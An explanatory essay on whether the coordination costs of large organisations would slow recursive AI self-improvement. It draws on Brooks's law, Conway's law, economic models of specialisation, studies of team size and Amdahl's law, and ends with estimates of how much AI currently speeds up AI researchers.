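# Would the coordination costs of large organisations slow AI self-improvement?

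## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building their successors. Some researchers expect this to produce a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, because each round of improvement would make the next one quicker. Others doubt it, partly because large organisations tend to get less out of each additional worker as they grow. People have to divide the work, keep one another informed, wait for decisions and make separately built parts fit together. If AI development still requires this coordination when AI systems do most of the work, a huge workforce of artificial researchers might speed it up much less than people would expect from its size.

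The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the feedback loop in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. His argument includes no estimate of how long each round of design takes, and the dispute over friction is largely about that length of time.

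In the modern version, the designer is a large population of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human input) working inside an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation with no human intervention.

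Other writers use the term more loosely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires only that a system make itself meaningfully more capable and then use the improved version to improve further. By that definition the process may already have begun. The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, places the world in its early-to-middle stages, though nobody has yet achieved it in AISI's sense. The looser definition suits the question of friction better, because friction affects a half-automated loop as much as a complete one.

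A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or less. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that self-improvement will cause one. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, in which progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether this could happen and considers possible obstacles, including the time it takes to train each new system. The idea matters because new chip factories take years to build, and progress that needed no new chips would not have to wait for them.

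### What the loop has to get through

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's structure or a new way of filtering the training text. Researchers write code to try each idea and test it on small models, because a full-sized trial costs too much. They then have to combine the changes that worked, some of which can interfere with each other. Next comes pretraining, a long run on many thousands of chips in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of data. The developer then trains the model further on particular tasks and kinds of behaviour (post-training), tests it, and uses the lessons in the next round. Meanwhile, somebody has to secure chips, electricity, data and money.

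Linch groups all this into computing power, data and research work, and points out that AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Experiments still share the same limited computing power, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. AI must therefore make research work far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Linch compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. Linch uses the point to argue that AI must already be helping a great deal, but a sceptic can also use it to argue that very large gains in research work could yield modest gains in progress.

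### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the fullest case for friction in March 2026, in *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert breaks recursive self-improvement into three assumptions: the loop is closed, so models keep producing new models; it amplifies itself, so each model brings a bigger improvement than the last; and it keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development and expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. But Lambert argues that friction weakens all three assumptions, and that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

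One of Lambert's reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for instance, lets them run experiments autonomously to lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction error on text held back from training. But a lower loss does not reliably mean a model that people find more useful, and the best researchers are valuable because they make many ideas work together across many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must do without damaging the model elsewhere. In organisational terms this is an integration cost, the effort of combining separately made parts into a working whole. Lambert also cites AutoML, a field whose proponents promised in the late 2010s to automate model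 design, but which never changed researchers' jobs. That precedent is weak because AutoML searched among options that people had laid out for it, whereas today's agents write the code and choose some of the experiments. Lambert concedes that language models will go further than AutoML did.

The friction closest to the problems of large organisations is the diminishing return on extra agents. Lambert writes that a company may soon have the equivalent of 10,000 remote workers in a data centre but will find it nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but very few could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert ties this to Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps left unaccelerated limit how much a whole process can speed up. Here, those steps are the judgement of a few top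 researchers and the time that experiments take.

The example of the overstretched researcher shows a limit on human attention, which handing the planning to another AI system would seem to remove. Lambert answers that the same problem "will hit the AI models soon enough as well", and his argument depends heavily on this claim. The reason given is that copies of one model sample from the same distribution of solutions, so the thousandth agent mostly repeats what earlier ones have tried. Others have since made the same point. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that a self-improving loop needs diverse inputs, which many instances of the same training do not supply. (An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own working memory.) The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects ideas to grow more alike when everyone does research with the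 same or similar models, but suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the companies that rely on AI for research.

By September 2026, Lambert was describing a few organisations where thousands of agents worked simultaneously and "fairly productively" (*Where I stand on RSI*). This does not refute the March essay, because thousands of agents spread over a large staff may be only a handful per person, and Lambert had expected large gains in that range.

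The last friction on Lambert's list is politics. Research chips are expensive, a company's leaders decide who gets them and which bets to back, and no improvement in the models will remove those leaders from the process. Lambert rates the effect on the pace of progress as very minor on its own. Politics matters more as a reason to doubt that a company would ever give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run experiments from end to end.

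### The last five per cent

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay on the blog Technologik, argues that when a company has automated 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can set the speed of the whole process. That 5% might be taste, creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that needs "human time". Its author adds that executives in large organisations are more aware of such limits than researchers, who see only their own part of the work.

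The remark about executives is plausible, since approvals and disputes between departments eventually reach them. But it comes without evidence, and their experience is of organisations made up of people. Not all executives lean towards scepticism, either. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

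The essay also covers the huge amounts of capital needed for frontier training, which developers must sooner or later justify with revenue. Its author quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the company cannot order a trillion dollars' worth of computing power for 2027 because it would go bankrupt if growth arrived a year later than forecast. Faster research does not remove this constraint by itself, because customers have to adopt the products first.

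The Technologik author raises the obvious objection that a new technology need not pass through the old bottlenecks. Indian drug makers in the 1990s avoided the costs of Western research by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture, and AI systems might likewise find ways of doing research that skip the slow human steps. The author answers that the Indian approach still took years of trial and of dealing with regulators. That is a fair account of the history, but many of those years went on factories and permits, and a company needs much less of either to change how it runs its own experiments.

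Much of the essay is instead about how long courts, regulators, power grids and customers take to absorb what AI companies build. Those delays affect how fast the economy changes, but they affect AI development only indirectly, through revenue and data from use. A company could therefore in principle go through a software intelligence explosion while the outside world had barely reacted. The two essays also reach different conclusions. Lambert expects friction to keep progress roughly linear for the next few years, while the Technologik author expects a "super-exponential flywheel" to start turning eventually, but later and more slowly than enthusiasts suppose.

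### The complexity brake

Lambert traces the argument back to Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), Allen and Greaves set out to rebut the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would surpass all human capabilities by 2045. Their central idea was the "complexity brake", which holds that progress slows as scientists go deeper into a natural system, because they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories grow more complicated. Their main example was the human brain, and they held that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

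That last premise has held up poorly. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen saw three routes to the software: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Developers of language models took a version of the last route and made a great deal of progress with little understanding of the brain. Lambert can still apply the general idea of the brake to the models themselves, which become more intricate to build with each generation.

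A complexity brake differs from a coordination cost. The brake makes the next problem harder for anyone who attempts it, even someone working alone, while coordination costs make a group slower than the sum of its members on a problem of any given difficulty. Specialisation connects the two, because when a problem demands more kinds of knowledge than one person can hold, more people have to work together on it. A reader of *The Complexity Brake*, a blog post in which the economist Arnold Kling quoted Allen and Greaves, made much the same point. The reader preferred to call it a "coordination" brake, arguing that most of what people now want to achieve depends on a long series of steps and brings a benefit only when all of them work.

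### The reply

A simple reply to these arguments is that organisations of people are slow because of human limits, and copies of an AI lack many of those limits. The copies start with the same knowledge and don't need to be hired or trained for months. Good had made this point by 1962, writing in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that machines could exchange information so well that they would act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees and their "slow medium of speech". If the machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. In a note to the same essay, Good also raised the counter-argument, asking whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, would run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries can. However, Good found other explanations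 of the limits on human intelligence more acceptable.

### Where friction sits, and what it can do

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for frictions in different places. Some friction arises among the people still involved in AI development, who approve experiments, allocate chips and decide what to build. Lambert's overstretched researcher and the Technologik author's last 5% are examples. This friction can fall as people hand over more of the work, but the work they keep accounts for more of the remaining delay once everything around it is fast. Narayanan predicts that people will keep the tasks that are hard to specify but still essential. He thinks they should keep them, and so accept some friction deliberately, because those tasks give them their chances to stay in control.

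Friction can also arise among the AI instances, if they duplicate one another's work, lose information when they pass it on, or produce parts that do not fit together. This friction would remain even after people were no longer involved, and it would probably grow with the number of instances. Finally, friction can arise between the developer and its suppliers of chips, power and capital. Automating research inside the company does little to reduce this directly. A software intelligence explosion would not have to wait for new chips, but its experiments would still compete for the chips the company already had.

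Wherever friction occurs, it can delay an explosion or prevent one, depending on how fast it grows from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose the first new generation takes twelve months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times run twelve, six, three and one and a half months, and so on. This is an explosion, because the total never passes 24 months however many generations follow. If friction doubles each of those times, the limit becomes 48 months, so the explosion comes two years later but is otherwise unchanged. But if friction doubles with every generation, perhaps because each one means coordinating far more agents, it exactly cancels the gain. Every generation then takes twelve months, and there is no explosion.

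A fixed delay gives a result in between. If a step that never gets quicker adds three months to each generation, the time per generation shrinks towards three months but no further. Progress settles at about four generations a year, which rules out an explosion in the strict sense. Takeoff could still be fast if two or three generations were enough to go from human-level to far superhuman AI.

A delay like this is hard to see early on, when it makes up only three of the fifteen months. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. In the example with the fixed delay, the pace also more than doubles between the first and third generations.

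## Why do large engineering organisations slow down as they grow?

Between 1963 and 1966, IBM built OS/360, the operating system for its new family of mainframes. The project took roughly 5,000 person-years. At its peak more than 1,000 people worked on it, including clerks and machine operators as well as programmers. Frederick Brooks, who managed the project, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) why adding people to a software project speeds it up so little.

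Managers of the time measured jobs in man-months, the number of workers multiplied by the number of months. Brooks accepted this as a measure of cost but not of progress. Workers and months are interchangeable only when people can divide a task without talking to one another, as when they pick cotton. Other tasks, including much debugging, cannot be divided at all because the steps have to be done in order. Most software falls in between, because people can share out the work but their parts have to fit together.

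Dividing a project among more people adds two kinds of work, training and communication. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so training effort rises in proportion to the number of people. Communication can grow much faster. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million, so 200 times as many people form about 41,000 times as many pairs. This is a worst case, since few projects need every worker to deal with every other.

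### Adding people to a late project

In an example from Brooks, three people have four months to do a job estimated at twelve person-months, but the first month's work takes them two. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on. At the end of that month, five people have one month to do seven person-months of work. Dividing the job five ways instead of three also wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

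Training alone does not make the project later. Five people could finish the remaining work in 1.4 months, which is 4.4 months after the start, whereas the original three would have needed five months. Redividing the work and doing extra testing would have to add another three person-months to cancel out the time saved, and Brooks gave no figure for either. He admitted to "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated what became known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

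The software engineer Steve McConnell came to think the law was wrong for most projects. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) called a month of training "absurdly conservative", because three people could hardly have done enough work in two months to need that much explaining. If the newcomers needed no training and the team lost no work, the five would finish in 3.8 months, ahead of the original deadline. McConnell also argued that a project that misses its revised date may simply have had an unrealistic estimate. According to a survey he cited, the average business software project overran its schedule by 120%. A team that thinks it is three weeks from finishing may be six months away, which leaves plenty of time for new people to become useful.

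McConnell still accepted that every project eventually reaches a point where adding staff does harm. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (Communications of the ACM, 2019) also agreed that 36 people cannot do in a month what three do in a year, but denied that Brooks's law follows. He preferred the idea that every project has a shortest possible schedule, which no amount of hiring can beat. This claim is weaker than Brooks's law and easier to defend, but it still implies a limit on how much a larger workforce can speed up a project.

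### What a hierarchy saves and what it loses

Organisations avoid most of those 50 million pairs by arranging people in a tree. If everyone except the head has one manager, 10,000 people need only 9,999 reporting links. But messages then have to pass through more people. With seven people reporting to each manager, a company of 50 has three levels, and a company of 10,000 has six. Two engineers at the bottom of different branches may be ten links apart in the larger company. If each handover took a day, a question would take two working weeks to arrive. If each person also passed on 90% of the relevant detail, only about 35% would reach the other engineer.

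In practice the engineers would telephone each other. Brooks described the tree as a structure of authority that only roughly matches how people need to communicate. Companies compensate with committees, task forces and staff groups, each of which restores some of the links that the tree removed.

Brooks's team on OS/360 gave every programmer a copy of the project workbook, which held all the specifications and memoranda. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and the daily changes, which people had to file by hand, averaged about 150 pages. Switching to microfiche saved a million dollars and made the filing far easier, but the programmers still had to take in what had changed. David Parnas, a computer scientist, proposed the opposite, that programmers see only the precisely defined connections between their own part and the rest. Brooks thought it a "recipe for disaster" to depend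 on anyone defining those connections perfectly. Twenty years later, in the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he conceded that Parnas had been right.

Brooks also favoured Harlan Mills's plan for "surgical teams". In each team of ten, a chief programmer designs and writes the software, and the others support them with testing, tools, records and administration. A project with 200 people then has to coordinate only 20 designers, who form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900 among the whole staff. The plan reduces coordination by having fewer people make decisions, so it depends on finding 20 people good enough to make them.

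A small team can be too slow for a very big job. Brooks imagined ten people building OS/360, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, with another sevenfold gain from easier communication. Even then, they would have taken ten years. IBM could not wait that long, so it accepted the costs of a large organisation.

### Conway's law

The way an organisation divides its people also affects what they build. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. He reasoned that if two parts of a system have to work together, the groups designing them must talk to agree on how the parts connect, so a map of the system will resemble a map of who talked to whom. In one of his examples, a research company assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code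 for a machine, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Two compilers are weak evidence, and the resemblance could also arise because managers form groups to suit a design they have already chosen. Conway recommended organising people according to what the design requires, but he warned that the first design is almost never the best one. A better design requires different lines of communication, but by the time engineers find one, people have built their work around the existing groups. A large organisation may therefore keep a poor design because changing it would mean reorganising hundreds of people.

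Engineers often discover that parts work poorly together only when they combine them. Brooks's rule of thumb gave a third of a schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code, and a quarter each to testing the components and testing the complete system. Most of the projects he examined planned to spend less than half their schedule on testing, but ended up spending half. Many had seemed on time until they began testing the whole system. Lambert describes the same integration problem in the final stages of training a model.

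### How far people can divide the work

Economists approached the same problem by asking what limits specialisation. Adam Smith thought it was the size of the market, since a village cannot support a heart surgeon. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992, reprinted 1994) that the limit in modern economies is more often the cost of combining specialists' work.

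In their model, making a product involves many tasks, which n workers divide equally. Each worker becomes better at a narrower set of tasks, so the benefit per person, B, rises with n. The coordination cost per person, C, rises too. Net output per person is

y = B(H, n) − C(n),

where H is the general knowledge available. The most efficient team is the one at which the benefit of another specialist just equals the additional cost of coordination. Without that cost, everyone in the market would belong to a single team.

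Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a team of n people produces √n units of output but loses 0.05n units to coordination. Net output per person is then highest with 100 people, at 10 − 5 = 5 units. The team's total net output keeps rising until it has 225 people, although each person's net output is then only 3.75 units. At 400 people, net output falls to zero. If better tools halve the loss to 0.025n, net output per person peaks at 400 people instead of 100, and the peak doubles to 10 units. Better coordination can therefore make a much larger organisation worthwhile.

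Becker and Murphy use paediatricians to illustrate how coordination costs limit specialisation. A doctor who treated only one childhood illness would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to visit several such doctors to find out. Specialists do exist for cancer and liver disease, where the extra knowledge is worth the trouble. Specialisation also becomes more valuable as knowledge grows. No more than about 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the time of the article. Coordination costs affected how far specialisation grew but did not stop it.

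In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano, another economist, modelled an organisation in which front-line workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to specialists. The specialists solve most of those and send the hardest ones higher still. This saves everybody from learning everything, but each question takes up an expert's time. If workers meet ten problems a day and solve nine, a manager who can answer ten questions a day can support ten workers. If they solve only eight, the same manager can support five. Unfamiliar work therefore puts more pressure on the people at the top, where Lambert also places one of the limits on AI research. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that the early empirical work supports many of the theory's main implications.

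### Why one firm does not do everything

In *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937), Ronald Coase asked a broader version of the question: why does one big firm not carry out all production? Buying something on the market takes effort, because the buyer has to discover prices and negotiate contracts. A firm avoids much of that by employing people and directing them. But he argued that the cost of organising each additional activity tends to rise, and that managers with more to oversee make worse use of people and materials. A firm stops growing when organising one more activity inside it costs as much as buying it outside or leaving it to another firm.

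Coase thought that limit could change. He expected the telephone, the telegraph and better management to let firms grow. But cheaper communication also helps firms deal with outsiders, and he noted that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work internally.

Later economists paid more attention to conflicting interests inside firms. Becker and Murphy draw on Bengt Holmström's work on shirking, which becomes more tempting as each member's share of the output shrinks. If 100 people share their earnings equally, someone whose extra effort earns the team £100 receives £1. Specialists who can't be replaced may also demand more than their share, and larger teams have more of these specialists. Both problems would remain even if messages travelled instantly and everyone understood them perfectly.

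Managers' incentives can make a team too large. Conway observed that a manager who misses a deadline without having used every available person looks negligent, so managers add people even when the designers would prefer to keep thinking. A manager's prestige may also depend on the size of the budget. Some of the inefficiency of big projects therefore comes from unneeded people, and an organisation could remove it without improving communication.

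### Do larger teams really produce less?

Early figures suggested that programmers produced much less when their work needed a lot of coordination. Joel Aron of IBM studied nine large systems and found that programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions per person-year when they had very few interactions, 5,000 when they had some, and 1,500 when they had many. John Harr of Bell Laboratories reported on four programs of broadly similar length. Teams of 83 and 60 programmers produced 515 and 630 words of code per person-year, while teams of 9 and 13 each produced more than 2,200.

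Brooks, who collected these figures, warned against blaming team size for the whole difference, because the larger Bell teams were writing control programs, which were harder than the translators the smaller teams wrote. Another study found that effort rose with program length to the power of 1.5, so doubling the length took about 2.8 times the work. But even programmers working alone took more than twice as long when a program doubled in length, so some of the slowdown on a large project comes from the problem itself, and a smaller team would face it too.

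Newer studies of open-source developers, who build software in public, contradict one another. In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer analysed 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) by over 30,000 developers. They found that output per person fell as teams grew, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) defended the opposite result, that output grows faster than the number of contributors.

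The two sides had chosen different projects. The 58 were active and popular, with more than 50 developers each, whereas the opposing research used a random sample of 164, in which small projects were far more common. Small projects may well gain from extra contributors, and *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) cites another study that found the same in projects with fewer than 20. It is also hard to say who belongs to an open-source team. A core group may write up to 90% of the code, while many others contribute once and leave. The 58 projects averaged only about 19 commits per developer, so many of those developers are unlikely to have been regular members. Counting them all makes output per person look low, even if they took up almost none of the core group's time.

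Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to settle how team size affects productivity, using what they believed was the largest curated collection of GitHub projects for studying team size. They compared several measures of productivity with team size and with patterns of collaboration. The relationship was consistently negative, according to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which re-examined the study because similar research had reached conflicting results. The negative finding is better supported for large projects, but it concerns output per person, which can fall while the team's total output rises, as in the example with 225 people.

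Research on teams suggests another possibility, that size changes the kind of work people do. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compared more than 50 million teams, and the version published in *Nature* in 2019 covered 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams scored higher on the disruption index, which is an average over later works. A later work counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The average is high when a paper has replaced earlier work and low when it has built on it. According to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), the researchers attributed the difference to willingness to take risks, which would make it more a matter of incentives than of communication.

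In October 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* disputed the result for scientific papers. It argued that the advantage of small teams is largely an artefact of the index, which critics say depends on how many references a paper lists. Wu and two colleagues replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They found that larger teams were still more likely to produce strongly developmental work after accounting for the length of the reference list, and argued that the critics' alternative index mistakes development for disruption. The dispute is unresolved, and neither result measures how fast a team works. If Wu is right, a large laboratory could still keep much of the advantage of small teams by dividing its researchers into them.

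### Google's shared repository

On OS/360, people struggled to keep up with 150 pages of changes a day. By 2015, more than 25,000 developers at Google were working on one shared codebase of about two billion lines. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that they made 16,000 changes on a typical workday, and automated systems made another 24,000. There are over 300 million possible pairs among 25,000 developers, but hardly any of those pairs had to speak to each other.

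Google's tools replaced much of the conversation between programmers. Almost everyone works on the latest version of the code, so teams seldom have to reconcile copies that have diverged over months. When a developer submits a change, an automated system rebuilds and tests the software that depends on it, and can undo the change if it causes widespread damage. Each directory has owners who must approve any change to it, and another developer usually reviews the details. A programmer can alter unfamiliar code without first finding out who uses it, because the tests will reveal many problems and the system will send the change to the right people.

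According to Google's guide to version control, the aim is for the human effort of managing code to grow more slowly than the team. That took heavy investment. Google found no existing product that could handle a repository of this size, so it had to build its own. Reviewers' time also remained scarce. A tool called Rosie could split a sweeping change into many small ones and send each to the appropriate owner, but it created so much reviewing that in 2013 Google set up a committee to decide which sweeping changes were worth it. The number of changes made through Rosie then fell.

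We can't tell from the figures whether a developer at Google gets more done than one at a small company, because a large company can have excellent tools and still lose months to approvals and arguments over priorities. But Google did control one problem that had troubled OS/360, and did so with about 25 times as many people, so how much an organisation slows down as it grows depends partly on its tools.

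### Sorting the costs by cause

The same delay can have different causes. A meeting may take two hours because people talk slowly, because nobody in the room knows the answer, or because two departments want the same budget. Faster communication would shorten the meeting in the first case but might not in the third. The table sorts the costs by cause, which also helps in judging which ones copies of an AI could avoid.

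| Cause | What it costs | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow communication | Time spent in meetings and reading updates; delay and lost detail when messages pass through managers (Brooks, Conway) | Fewer people who need to agree; direct contact; shared records |
| Slow training | Newcomers' learning time and the time of those who teach them (Brooks; McConnell thinks the cost smaller) | Adding people early; better documentation |
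| Conflicting incentives | Shirking, bargaining over shares, and teams larger than the work needs (Becker and Murphy, Conway) | Trust, enforceable contracts, and rewards for keeping teams small |
| Scattered knowledge | Searching for the right expert, queues for that expert's time, and poor decisions by distant managers (Garicano, Coase) | Broader knowledge among workers; clear routes to experts; searchable code |
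| Dependencies within the task | Waiting for earlier steps, fitting parts together, testing the whole, and redoing work after a design change (Brooks, Conway) | Well-defined connections between parts and automated tests, though some steps must still follow others |

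## How fast can AI development go while some steps stay at human pace?

Amdahl's law gives how much faster a whole process gets when only some of its steps speed up. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which can split up some parts of a calculation but have to do others one after another. The same arithmetic applies to a company where AI systems do most of the work and people do the rest.

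Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of it go s times faster. That share now takes p/s, while the remainder still takes 1 − p. The whole project takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. If AI does 95% of the work at that speed, the project takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the original time, which makes it about 6.9 times faster. Even if that 95% took no time, the remaining 5% would limit the project to being 20 times faster.

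In the 95% example, human steps grow from 5% of the total time to 34% when AI works ten times faster, and to 84% when it works 100 times faster. In the 100-times case, the project would spend most of its time waiting for people but still run almost 17 times faster than before. Complaints about human bottlenecks therefore don't rule out very rapid progress.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the last 5% of a process can set its speed. If that 5% stays at human pace, the process can still become up to twenty times faster, and a company at that limit would do a year's work in about 18 days. Human steps would limit research to twice its old speed only if they used to take half the time. Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress would therefore require human steps to make up about that share, or some other friction, such as problems that get harder as fast as the work speeds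 up.

The share p is a share of elapsed time, which can differ greatly from the share of tasks. A company might automate 95 of its 100 tasks and find that the other five, including a long safety review, had taken half the elapsed time before automation. But a review that runs alongside other work adds delay only if it finishes last.

### What the law leaves out

In Amdahl's formula the slow step never gets shorter, but a company can often shorten it by moving people there. Suppose that in the 80% example, programmers whose work AI has taken over help to check results, and the checking takes half as long. The project's time falls from 0.28 to 0.18 of its original length, and the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 5.6. This works only if adding people speeds up the step, which it doesn't when an executive has to choose between two training plans.

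AI can also take over parts of the slow step. If the last 5% became three times faster, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 20 times to 60. The limit therefore holds only for a given division of labour between people and machines, which each generation of models may change.

The incentive to shorten the human step grows as the rest of the work speeds up. When AI does its 95% of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 6.9. Doubling AI's speed again raises that to 10.3, while halving the time the human step takes raises it only to 8.3. When AI is already 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 16.8. Doubling AI's speed then raises it to 18.3, but halving the human step's time raises it to 29.

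A company can also do more of the work that AI has sped up to reduce the work that still moves at human pace. A researcher who has time to code only one experiment must choose it carefully. If agents can code ten, the first choice matters less, provided there are enough chips to run them. Amdahl's formula does not account for this substitution, because it assumes that the project always needs the same mix of work.

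### When one kind of work can replace another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gave two examples in a July 2026 note. Extra left shoes are nearly useless without right shoes, so σ is close to zero. Butter and margarine can replace each other, so σ is high.

In AI research, the two inputs might be code and everything else, including thinking, writing and discussing results. If producing a given amount of code takes 1% less time relative to the rest, researchers who make the best use of their time will raise the ratio of code to other work by σ%. If σ is 1, they divide their time as before. They spend a smaller share of it on coding if σ is below 1, because they soon have all the code they can use, and a larger share if σ is above 1.

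Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. In the standard model with a constant elasticity, a researcher's overall speed-up is

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law, with β in place of p and g in place of s. As σ approaches 1, it becomes U = g^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

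The overall speed-up depends heavily on the elasticity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, their output is multiplied by 1.8 with an elasticity of 0, 3.2 with an elasticity of 1 and 5.5 with an elasticity of 2.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Kwa avoided part of this uncertainty by starting from how much code people produced, which is easier to observe than how much faster they worked. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate "serial researcher uplift". An uplift of three means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times faster, which is different from having three times as many researchers.

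The estimate depends on several assumptions. Researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which was roughly the median answer when Kwa asked people what seemed reasonable. AI gives no help with anything else. The new code is as good and as concise as the old, and researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is then the square root of eight, or 2.83. Kwa repeated the calculation with other elasticities:

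| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes, because the figure is fixed at eight and the other quantities have to adjust to match it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have cut their coding time, so each hour must yield far more code. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough.

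This stability is partly luck, because the reported rise in code output is very near the level, about 7.4 times, at which Kwa shows that the effects cancel almost exactly. For a twentyfold rise, changing the elasticity from 1 to 2 would move the estimated uplift from 4.5 to 6.0, so the method will become less precise if code output keeps growing.

The eightfold rise is also more than Amdahl's law would allow if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero). Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because researchers who had spent half their time coding would move that time to the other work and do twice as much of it. Kwa concludes that an elasticity of zero is impossible under these assumptions, and thinks one below 0.5 is unlikely because it would mean that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding.

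Someone confident that human judgement is a strict bottleneck could instead take the same figure as a sign that most of the extra code does nothing for research. To tell which reading is right, we would need some measure of what the code achieved, which a line count doesn't provide.

Kwa considered ways the extra code might be worth less than it seems. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. In one version of the model, the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on the rest, for example 2.8 times against 22.6. The estimated uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

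AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters.

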